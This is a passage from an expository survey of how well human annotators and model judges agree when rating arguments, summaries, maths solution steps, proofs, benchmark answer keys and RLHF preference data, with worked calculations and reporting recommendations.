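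Annotators have agreed less on simpler questions. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) describes a project that asked annotators only whether they would recommend an argument to a friend for use in a speech. The average κ was 0.12. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which legal argument in each of 180 pairs was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs, though the arguments in some pairs may have been nearly equal in quality.

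The 2025 review, by contrast, argues that low agreement even among the experts who developed the taxonomy clearly shows that judgments of quality are subjective. But inconsistent scoring would also lower α, and repeated ratings would help distinguish inconsistency from subjectivity.

The definitions provide a better argument for the review's position. Effectiveness depends on the audience, so guidelines could specify one, such as undecided voters, and researchers could then measure whether the argument changes those voters' minds. Cogency is harder to specify because it requires premises that are "rationally worthy of being believed". Someone who thinks murderers forfeit their right to life will reject the first premise of the death penalty argument and so deny that the argument is cogent. Guideline writers could settle that disagreement only by taking a side on the death penalty. Raters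 would then agree more, but a model trained on their scores might learn the guideline writers' moral view as if it were part of good reasoning.

An evaluator who wants to test reasoning alone could tell raters to assume the premises are true and judge only how well they support the conclusion. The dimension in the taxonomy closest to this is local sufficiency, on which the experts' α was 0.27, compared with 0.44 for overall quality.

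## Model judges compared with human panels

Asking people to rate every argument a model writes is slow and expensive, so many teams have another language model do the grading. They use this "model judge" to compare systems and sometimes to supply rewards in training. To check the judge, they collect human ratings on a sample and compare how closely the judge agrees with people to how closely people agree with each other. If the two figures are similar, they usually report that the judge is as good as a human.

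Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check which known arguments appeared in 6,645 answers to controversial questions. On 200 items, Haiku's κ with two human annotators was 0.90 and 0.89, compared with 0.85 between the annotators. The comparison is fair because each figure measures agreement between two individual labellers. Haiku agreed with these two people at least as closely as they agreed with each other, but a different pair might have read the answers differently.

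### One judge, two panels

Few data sets can show how much the choice of people matters, because few have two separate panels rating the same items. SummEval does. It contains 1,600 news summaries, written by 16 systems that each summarised the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had one of Alibaba's models, Qwen2.5-32B, rate the summaries too, and calculated these correlations:

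| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the experts' average | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.433 | 0.594 |
| One expert with the other two | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.794 | 0.595 |
| Judge with the crowd's average | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.073 |
| One crowdworker with the other four | 0.627 | 0.628 | 0.618 | 0.613 |
| Experts' average with the crowd's average | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.052 | 0.072 |

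A team with only the experts' relevance ratings would report that the judge matched a human expert, while a team with only the crowd's ratings would report that the judge was nearly useless.

A better judge would probably not have predicted the crowd's ratings more accurately, since the experts predicted them no better than Qwen did. Narayanan also tried six sizes of Qwen, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest. From smallest to largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

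Correcting for noise doesn't reveal the problem either. For coherence, the panel averages are already fairly reliable, at 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd, so the attenuation formula raises the judge's correlation only from 0.568 to 0.64 with the experts and from 0.030 to 0.033 with the crowd.

Narayanan's more useful check measured how much of the variation in each panel's ratings depends on which system wrote the summary. It was 18% to 34% for the experts but about 1% for the crowd, which is what chance would produce. The crowd's ratings, though reliable, therefore can't be used to rank the 16 systems.

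It is unclear what the crowd was rating. The source article explains only 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's ratings, and chance alone would give 6%, although Narayanan says the ratings vary mainly by article. Since the crowd's average ratings have a reliability of about 0.83, roughly three quarters of their variation must reflect something the crowdworkers agreed on about individual summaries. Whatever they agreed on is almost unrelated to the system, the length of the summary or the experts' opinions.

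A data error could produce this pattern. If someone had attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the crowdworkers would still agree with each other and with nobody else. Narayanan verified the data by reproducing the published agreement within each panel, but that check would miss this error because each summary's five ratings would have moved together. SummEval reported the same near-zero correlation between the panels in 2021, so any mix-up would have to date from the original release. This is speculation, and the panels may have applied different standards.

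The experts rated everything twice, and the second time they could see each other's earlier scores. Their agreement (α) rose from 0.41 to 0.71, so the expert baseline in the table partly reflects the influence of those scores. The crowdworkers each rated once, without seeing anyone else's scores.

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models, now old, as judges on 20 data sets. On tasks with graded ratings, every model they compared correlated better with non-experts than with experts. However, the experts and non-experts mostly rated different material, so the tasks may explain some of that difference.

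### Giving the human the same test

Even with a single panel, the usual comparison can favour the model judge. Researchers often compare the judge with a pooled label, such as the median of all the ratings, but compare human raters with each other. A person would also score higher against a pooled label than against another rater, as the raters of spoken English did.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, corrected this by leaving out each rater in turn and comparing that person's scores with the median of the others. They re-analysed three software benchmarks:

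- 1,163 summaries of code, with three raters each
- 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers explain a change, with six raters each
- 124 pieces of code that nine students rated for readability

The judge for each benchmark was the one that had done best in the original study. The table gives Krippendorff's α for five of the nine comparisons.

| | Judge with the pooled label | People with each other | One person with the others' pooled label |
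|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of summaries, Java | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Adequacy of summaries, Python | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Readability of code | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

In the last two rows, the judge does better than people by the usual comparison but worse than the matched baseline in the final column, although those two gaps could be due to chance. The judges fall below the matched baseline in all nine comparisons, and clearly so in the other seven.

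Newer models did not close the gap. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each beat the original judge in at most four of the nine comparisons. They used prompts that the original studies had chosen for older models, and α is lower for a judge that ranks items well but marks more harshly than people do. Better prompts might therefore narrow the gap somewhat.

### Separating clear items from disputed ones

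A single overall agreement figure combines items that everyone agrees on with items that divide the panel. This can hide important errors by a judge, according to *Beyond correlation* (2024), which reported agreement separately for different levels of human certainty. He and colleagues did the same with the matched baseline.

On the Java summaries where all three raters gave different scores for adequacy, GPT-4-turbo had an α of 0.45 with the pooled label, compared with 0.02 for a left-out human. The way the researchers chose these items could produce this gap even if the model judges no better than a human. If they select a summary because two raters gave it 2 and 5, a new rater who gives it a 3 or a 4 will be closer to the middle than either of them, even without better judgment.

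To test this, He and colleagues had one human rater act as the judge and used disagreement between the other two to select the summaries. The human judge beat the matched baseline by 0.48, while GPT-4-turbo beat it by 0.26 on the same summaries.

Selecting only unanimous items has the opposite effect, because human agreement is then 1.00 by definition. When unanimity was determined without the left-out rater's labels, human agreement on the unanimous commit messages fell to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why". GPT-4's agreement was still significantly lower on both.

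The cleanest solution is to have some raters sort the items and others score them, which takes at least six raters per item. For the disputed "why" ratings, GPT-4 led people by 0.24 in the usual comparison, by 0.06 against the matched baseline, and by 0.03 when separate groups of three raters were used.

He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), for ranking many judges. For each item, let J be the average distance between the judge's score and the human scores, H the average distance between the humans' own scores, and R the average distance to be expected from a scorer who picks at random. Then

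HCA = Σ w(R − J) / Σ w(R − H), where w = max(0, R − H)

A judge that does no better than random scoring gets 0, and one whose scores are as close to people's ratings as those ratings are to each other gets 1. The weight w is higher for items on which people agree. If random scores are spread evenly from 1 to 5, human ratings of 5, 5 and 5 give R = 2 and H = 0, and the item has a weight of 2. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 give R = 1.73 and H = 2.67, and the item has a weight of 0.

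A score above 1 doesn't prove that a judge is better than people. A system of several cooperating models scored 1.13 on readability, but the students agreed so little that the random and human reference points were close together.

### Similar kappas from different samples

Comparing a judge with individual annotators avoids the pooling problem, but only if judge-human and human-human agreement are measured on the same items. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied how models respond when a user disputes their answer. The judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, sorted 32,340 replies by whether the model had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim. Agreement (κ) was 0.52 between the judge and a human expert, and 0.54 between two experts. Alnasser and colleagues suggest that the labels are hard for anyone to apply, and that the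 judge is not especially bad at applying them.

The judge and the expert agreed on 70.9% of 320 replies. Another expert also labelled 100 of those replies. The two experts agreed on 69 of them, and the judge gave their shared answer on only 31 of those 69 (44.9%).

The judge did worse than the human experts on the shared sample. The experts matched each other 69% of the time, while the judge had at most 93 matches out of 200 when compared with each expert in turn, or 46.5%. That total counts two matches for each of 31 agreed replies and one for each of the 31 disputed replies, where the judge could match at most one expert. To equal the experts' rate, it would have needed to give the shared answer on at least 54 of the 69 agreed replies.

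Either the 100 replies were unusually hard compared with the rest of the 320, or one of the published figures is wrong. The judge matched the first expert on at most 62 of the 100, even if it sided with that expert in every dispute. It must then have matched the expert on at least 165 of the other 220, or 75%.

The judge was much better at telling whether a model had kept or dropped its claim than at separating the finer categories. When Alnasser and colleagues merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced", the judge matched the experts' shared answer 85.2% of the time. Their finding that models kept their claims, intact or softened, in about 83% of replies is therefore more trustworthy than its split into 65% maintained and 18% modified.

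### Deciding whether a judge can replace an annotator

None of these comparisons says how close to people a judge has to be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, check whether the judge or that annotator agrees better with the rest.
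2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε. If so, the judge beats that annotator.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

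The allowance reflects the cost of hiring people. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Given enough items, a judge with a share of 0.75 could therefore beat an expert with 0.90. A judge that passes is good enough to justify the savings but may still be worse than the people it replaces.

With plain instructions, none of the six models passed on SummEval's expert ratings. Two passed on average when given four worked examples, which probably showed how the experts used the scale.

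Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for labels, a judge that always gives the panel's majority answer gets a perfect score. If the left-out annotator chose the majority label, the judge ties. If not, the judge matches more of the remaining annotators than the left-out annotator does, because leaving that annotator out removes a vote only from the label they chose. The test therefore can't show that a judge reasons better than the panel.

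The test also requires the same annotators to label every item, which many projects can't arrange. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. Their method repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks how much α falls. By default, a judge passes if disagreement (1 − α) rises by no more than a tenth. They tested 18 judges on 20 data sets, and 71 of the 201 combinations passed. With the best of five prompts for each judge, 95 passed, though picking the best of five will let some pass by luck.

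Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Both SummEval panels meet that condition, but Narayanan's judge would almost certainly fail the test with the crowd. Replacing one of three crowdworkers with a judge whose ratings are unrelated to theirs would leave only one of the three pairs of raters in agreement, so α would fall from about 0.49 to perhaps 0.17, while the test allows a drop of only about 0.05. A judge can pass with a mixed panel while disagreeing with a smaller group within it, so Omar and colleagues suggest testing each group separately.

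### When more than one rating is acceptable

These tests treat each person's label as that person's whole opinion. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) that a rater who has to pick one label may have thought several were reasonable.

Suppose 60 of 100 readers label the bridge argument "convergent" and 40 label it "linked". Each reader may think the other label is wrong, or all 100 may find both labels reasonable, with 60 leaning towards "convergent". If a model judge answers "linked", 60 readers would consider it wrong in the first case and none would in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish cases like these, even when raters make no errors, unless the options include one for every combination of labels that a rater might accept. Here that would mean adding "either". Alternatively,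 raters can tick every label they consider reasonable.

Forcing a choice between two answers can also give a good judge a low score. Suppose human raters and a model would both accept either "yes" or "no" as a reasonable answer to whether a comment is toxic. If the humans usually choose "no" and the model chooses "yes", this will count as a disagreement. A judge that chooses as people do in such cases might score higher while making more mistakes on clear ones.

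Guerdan and colleagues tested five judges on a set of toxicity labels. The annotators had made forced choices, so the researchers had to assume what share of those who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Assuming none would, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge, matching people's keep-or-remove decisions on 61% of comments. Assuming 30% would, Mistral Small was the best, at 84%, and Sonnet fell to 55%. Mistral Small matched only 6% of decisions under the first assumption, so it was probably labeling almost everything toxic. Nobody asked the annotators whether they would also have accepted "toxic", so the labels can't show which assumption is right.

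The paper's later version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Validation with forced choices selected a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected using all the ratings people found acceptable.

Letting raters accept several labels does not necessarily raise annotation costs. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one such rating per item was as useful for choosing a judge as three forced choices, as long as the options covered every combination of acceptable labels.

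### A short reporting rule

Anyone who reports a judge's agreement with people should name the panel, match the baseline and split by consensus.

Researchers should say who the panel's raters were, how many there were, what they were asked and whether they saw each other's answers. For a matched human baseline, they should score a left-out rater on the same items as the judge and against the same kind of target, and state how many items are behind each figure. They should report results for clear and disputed items separately, preferably with one group of raters sorting the items and another scoring them. He and colleagues add that any claim that a judge can replace people should cover only the tasks and levels of consensus where the judge has proved reliable, and that people should still review disputed items.

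Most published data sets don't contain enough information to follow the whole rule. Narayanan examined 13 resources for validating judges and found that only SummEval allows a comparison of two panels on individual items from several systems. ChaosNLI gives the number of people who chose each label but doesn't identify them, so nobody can divide its 100 annotators into panels. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of ratings of chatbot replies, keep only the three annotators who agreed most, out of up to five. That inflates the human baseline and gives a judge no credit for agreeing with an excluded annotator.

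## Marking steps, proofs and answer keys

Annotators disagree even about mathematics and physics, which suggests that differences in their standards and values aren't the only cause. Two readers can both be right about the bridge argument, but not when they disagree about whether a line of algebra follows from the one before it. How well annotators agree depends on what they have to mark. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had six annotators independently check 18 model-written solutions to difficult physics questions. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on the final answer 93% of the time, and on whether the reasoning contained an error 86% of the time. They agreed on which step was the first error only 43% of the time, or 64% if a neighbouring step counts as a match.

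### Finding the first wrong step

Developers want to know exactly which step is wrong because they use step labels to train and test process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only its final answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRM800K, an early collection of about 800,000 step labels on solutions to competition maths problems. Labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and in the main phase they stopped at the first negative step.

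To join that phase, a labeler had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. This checks labelers against the researchers, not against each other, so two people who each scored 75% could still disagree on up to half of the questions. The neutral label was for ambiguous steps, such as valid but subtly misleading ones, and it let the researchers postpone deciding how to treat them. That decision hardly affected the results of their reward model, which picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems when they counted neutral steps as good and for 77.4% when they counted them as bad.

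*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiads. Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics had to identify the earliest wrong step or say that there was none. They hesitated so much over the harder problems that the researchers gave them reference solutions.

Three annotators labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and then a fifth, until three had given the same answer. If that never happened, they discarded the solution, and they lost about 30% of all solutions this way. For the ones they kept:

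| | GSM8K (grade school) | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three annotators unanimous, faulty solutions | 66.7% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| First three annotators unanimous, sound solutions | 95.9% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 80.1% |
| Solutions with a correct final answer but a wrong step | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |

Part of the gap between the first two rows is expected, because annotators have only one label for a sound solution but must choose among the steps when they find an error. Counting the discarded solutions, the first three annotators all agreed on only about 46% of what they labelled.

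Models are also better at detecting that a solution contains an error than at locating it. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on solutions to recent olympiad problems. GPT-5, the best of them, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on sound and faulty solutions) of 89.7% at deciding whether a solution contained an error, but 70.6% at identifying the first error.

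### Three markings of one solution

Suppose a problem asks for the smallest possible value of a + b, where a and b are positive numbers and ab = 36. A model writes:

1. The problem treats a and b alike, so take a = b.
2. Then a² = 36, so a and b are both 6.
3. The smallest possible value of a + b is therefore 12.

The answer is right, but nothing here rules out a smaller sum from two unequal numbers. The same reasoning would "prove" that 12 is the largest possible sum, although 1 and 36 add up to 37.

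One marker faults step 1, because symmetry does not justify assuming that a and b are equal. Another accepts step 1 as a sensible case to try but faults step 3, which uses the result for that case as if it covered every case. A third marker passes the solution because every statement in it is true, including the unproved claim that the minimum occurs when a = b.

Each marker could cite published guidelines. Zheng and colleagues count unwarranted assumptions as errors, which supports the first marker. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of models solving puzzles, also supports the first, because it told annotators to mark an error if they were unsure and the reasoning seemed "insufficiently justified". *TrajAudit* (2026), a data set on coding agents, counts a step as wrong only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction, so a similar rule for mathematics would support the second marker.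 Yeadon and colleagues do not treat a plausible claim as false just because its justification is incomplete, which supports the third. Pandit and colleagues fault every step that relies on an earlier mistake, so they would probably mark all three steps wrong.

These rules can produce reliable labels that contradict each other. The three annotators for *PHANTOM RECALL* agreed 89% to 93% of the time, but a model that had learned the rule from the physics study would lose points on their labels. Yeadon and colleagues also found that exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and then drops it, caused the most disagreement in their pilot. They decided to count a false claim as an error even if the model makes it while exploring.

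### What happens to disputed solutions

Zheng and colleagues' rule for discarding solutions doesn't remove every dispute. If annotators choose between only two answers, one of them always gets at least three of the five votes, so the solution stays in the test. If 60% of experts would fault step 1 of the example and 40% would fault step 3, the answer key will name step 3 about 32% of the time. If 40% would fault step 1, 30% would fault step 3 and 30% would find no error, the researchers will discard the solution 36% of the time. Otherwise the key could be any of the three answers, and a model that chose a different one would lose the point.

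The five experts must have given at least three different answers for each solution that Zheng and colleagues discarded. Some of these solutions probably had several defensible markings, and others may have been too hard for the annotators. In both cases, removing them narrows the test to finding errors that experts can agree on. Suppose a model finds the first error in 90% of the remaining solutions but would find it in only half of the discarded 30%. It scores 90%, although it would succeed on only 78% of all the solutions. Zheng and colleagues warn of this bias. It matters for oversight because people most need a reliable checker for the solutions they can't settle on their own.

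They also removed a few solutions, under 1%, that the annotators had agreed were free of errors but that had a wrong final answer. Unless the reference answer was wrong, several experts had missed the same mistake. This check can't catch mistakes that annotators miss in solutions with a correct final answer.

Other teams try to settle disagreements between annotators. The annotators for *LSR-Ben* (2026), which covers logic and science, reviewed the conflicting labels and the reasons for them, then decided again. In the finished data, one of the three annotators still dissented on 8% to 28% of solutions, depending on the subset. Pandit and colleagues used 52 annotators, who spent an average of 90 minutes marking each solution, and then held three rounds of review. Reviews like these catch slips, but the agreement that follows is no longer independent.

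For the main part of the physics study, Yeadon and colleagues combined labels from physicists with labels that two models produced by debating each other. When both sides identified a wrong step, they chose the same one 51% of the time. The lead author resolved the conflicts without knowing which side had proposed which label. That one person's judgment decided 42 of the 237 labels, including 16 of the 24 on solutions with a correct answer but an error in the reasoning. Those solutions are the best test of whether a checker can judge reasoning independently of the answer.

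Giving checkers the correct answer can make this problem harder to see. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to check the solutions. Telling the models the correct answer raised their average balanced accuracy from 0.64 to 0.80, but they got no better at finding errors in solutions that reached the correct answer. The researchers then told seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer was correct, and the share of these solutions they flagged fell by 66 percentage points. Human annotators might also rely on a supplied answer. Lightman and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and Pandit and colleagues gave annotators either final answers or full reference solutions, which could have raised agreement without making anyone check the steps more carefully.

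Some teams now have models label the steps. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) uses two models from different companies to reduce the risk of shared mistakes, and their agreement on each step determines how people review it. But model labellers can also struggle with reasoning. *PRO-Step* (2026) compared labels from an open model with those of a stronger one and found a κ of 0.82 on steps that gave an answer, but only 0.12 on intermediate reasoning. The 0.12 is uncertain because reasoning made up only a tenth of the sample, and the labellers had to judge whether each reasoning step added "new useful information", a vaguer question than whether it was correct.

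### Marking whole proofs

A marker who grades a whole proof doesn't have to pick out a particular step. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), the largest of three recent studies, had 13 former olympiad contestants and finalists in their countries' selection rounds pass or fail proofs written by models. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) used the 0–7 scale of the major olympiads, as did *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which planted errors in correct solutions instead of collecting proofs with natural mistakes.

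| | Dekoninck and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Ospanov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 5,062 | 435 | 48 |
| Marks | Pass or fail | 0 to 7 | 0 to 7 |
| Share marked by more than one expert | About 10% | 41% | All |
| Experts gave the same mark | 90.4% | – | 58% |
| Experts within one point | – | 87.5% | 85% |

Two experts picking marks from 0 to 7 at random would be within a point of each other 34% of the time, so these experts agreed on a great deal. But even when each planted error corresponded to a deduction in the marking scheme, two experts gave different marks to 20 of the 48 solutions.

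Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from the 90.4% agreement rate that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time, assuming that judges err independently and are equally likely to err in either direction. But they also report that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. The judges passed 43% of all proofs, so if they never failed a sound proof and only missed faults, the same agreement rate would mean that each judge missed about 8% of the faulty proofs. About one in eight of the proofs they passed would then be faulty. Errors too subtle for either judge to catch would raise that share without lowering agreement.

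GPT-5 matched the judges' labels on 90.8% of proofs, about as often as the judges matched each other. If GPT-5's mistakes were independent of theirs, it and the judges were each right about 95% of the time, and even a perfect grader would have matched only 95% of the labels. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best open models agreed with pass-or-fail labels as well as frontier models did, at 1% to 10% of the cost.

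Models have had more trouble with partial credit. Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with a version of κ that weights disagreements by the square of their size, so a three-point difference counts nine times as much as a one-point difference. The experts reached 0.76, higher than any of the 20 models tested. In the study by Ma and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 came within a point of the experts on 76.5% of proofs when it had a reference solution and a marking scheme, but on only 49.5% when it had neither. Without them, it also gave an average of 0.9 points too many.

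Some of that improvement probably comes from knowing the experts' conventions. Under a marking scheme, for instance, a correct reduction earns one point and a flawed lemma caps the mark at five. A grader without the scheme could find every error in a proof and still give a different mark. The experts used the same schemes, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written, so their 87.5% also measures how well people agree when the scoring rules are already set.

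Model graders are often too generous. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, had 48 experts mark over 1,300 university-level proofs written by models. Two experts marked each proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 was also too generous, by up to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

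A grader can rank models well and still be unreliable on individual proofs. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's average marks for 14 models correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. In a separate test, models sorted proofs into four categories, from incorrect to correct, and the best model matched the experts on only 54% of proofs. Averaging each model's marks over 30 problems explains part of the difference. The automatic grader also had reference solutions and marking guidelines, which the models in the second test lacked.

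### Wrong answers in the key

A test with short final answers avoids most of these marking problems, but only if its answers are right. Humanity's Last Exam, the source of the physics questions above, contains 2,500 expert-level questions in many subjects. In 2025 the research company FutureHouse used experts and AI to check its text-only chemistry and biology questions. As The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*, FutureHouse concluded that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers according to published research. The test's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check it fully.

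The test's creators then checked a health-related subset themselves and found that experts disputed 18% of the answers, or 25% under a counting method closer to FutureHouse's. The measured error rate of an answer key therefore depends on how researchers handle disagreement. Conflicting evidence in the literature also doesn't always make an answer wrong.

Physics had similar problems. Yeadon and colleagues reviewed 99 questions closely and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible answers. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, about metal fatigue, required a value for the maximum number of load cycles. The key assumed 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice, so a model that used it would lose the point despite reasoning correctly. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a systematic revision of the test, sorts the test's defects by whether they are in the question,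 the answer or the worked solution. A question that omits a necessary assumption needs a different repair from one that has the wrong answer.

The way questions were selected probably increased the share of wrong answers in the test's answer key. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) accepted questions only if leading models had failed them. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong answers in the key. If models answer 70% of the 950 sound questions correctly, only 285 of those remain. Nearly all of the 50 defective questions also remain, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. The share of wrong answers in the key rises from 5% to about 15%.

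Wrong answers in the key limit even a perfect model's score, as mistakes in majority labels do. A model that is always right would get about 84% on the physics questions, and 71% on chemistry and biology if all of FutureHouse's objections were correct. Wrong answers also narrow the gap between models' scores. With 16% of answers wrong, models that are right on 90% and 80% of questions would score about 76% and 67%, if neither ever matched a wrong answer.

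A wrong answer can often be corrected, unlike a dispute about argument quality. The Center for AI Safety, which created the test with Scale AI, maintains a revised version called HLE-Rolling. Scale Labs describes it as a replacement for use once models reach the original's "noise ceiling". The September 2026 release also replaced some easy questions with harder ones, so a change in a model's score between the two versions wouldn't show how much the wrong answers had lowered its score.

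### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can avoid disagreements over steps by writing a proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program then checks each step against fixed rules, and everyone who runs it on the same proof gets the same result. The program would not accept the three-step solution above until somebody supplied the missing argument. One such argument is that (a + b)² = (a − b)² + 4ab, which is at least 144, so a + b is at least 12.

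People still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what they meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 5 is 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b. A reader who took the minus sign in its usual sense would think Lean had verified something false.

A checker can easily test a proof against the wrong statement, as a dispute over AI proofs in November 2026 shows. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), a model acting as judge flagged 29 errors in an AI's proofs, and two experts with mathematical training reviewed them and overturned three. The judge had compared those proofs with a longer one by Heath and marked them down for omitting a case about the cube, which the statement being proved did not require.

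Lean could not have settled this, because it would have checked the proofs against whichever statement someone entered, with or without the cube case. A person would still have had to read the original to decide which statement was right. The same problem arises when a model translates an ordinary proof into a formal one, because the translation may change the claim. Ma and colleagues called this kind of translation brittle in 2025. Before relying on a formal proof, a team could have two experts independently compare the formal statement, including its definitions, with the original. This usually takes much less reading than the proof does, and the experts' agreement would show whether the statement is clear enough to rely on.

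## Preferences and rubrics as signals for training and oversight

No program can check whether one answer to a worried patient is better than another, so developers ask people which they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare answers, and developers train a "reward model" to predict their choices. The developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Disagreement between annotators therefore affects the finished model's behavior as well as its test scores.

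### What a reward model learns from a split vote

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry rule, which gives each answer a score and turns the gap between two scores, d, into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), so d = ln(P / (1 − P))

Training minimises cross-entropy, as with soft labels, so with enough votes the model's probability for A approaches the share of people who chose A. If 70 of 100 people chose A, d is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

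A 70–30 split in favour of A can arise because every annotator leans slightly towards A and would pick it seven times out of ten, or because 70% of annotators would always pick A and 30% would always pick B. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views, but two comparisons can, under mild conditions. Repeating the question illustrates why. Annotators who lean slightly would give the same answer twice only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while those with firm views always would.

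Further training can make a model give answer A almost every time, even if A's reward is only modestly higher than B's. In the standard method's ideal case, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(βd), where d is the reward gap and β controls how strongly training favours high rewards. A model that initially gives each answer half the time will give A 70% of the time if β is 1, but 99% of the time if β is 5. At the higher setting, the 30 people in the divided population who prefer B would almost never get it.

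With more than two answers, the way a team combines votes can also change which answer wins. Suppose 60 of 100 people rank closing the town's old bridge first, banning trucks from it second, and doing nothing last. The other 40 rank the truck ban first, doing nothing second, and closure last. Closure beats each alternative by 60 to 40. The truck ban loses to closure but beats doing nothing by 100 to 0, so it averages 70% of the votes across its two comparisons, while closure averages 60%. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by this average, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Training on every vote would therefore favour the truck ban, but training only on the majority choice for each pair would favour closure.

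### How far people agree on preferences

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. Those who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3%. If both outcomes are equally common, 72.6% agreement corresponds to a κ of about 0.45. Most comparisons had a label from only one contractor, so the data seldom showed which ones another contractor would have disputed.

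Researchers have found lower agreement in newer data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, report a weighted κ of 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref, another collection of judgments on chatbot answers. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared each pair of answers. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs. Even on the 2,885 pairs where neither group was divided, the experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

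Those differences nearly cancelled out in the overall results, and six models ranked the same under either group's labels. But Jha estimates that switching groups would change at least one model's position in 86% of ten-model rankings with the same range of scores. The effect on reward models is untested. Because they learn from many pairs at once, random differences between groups should affect them less than a consistent difference in taste.

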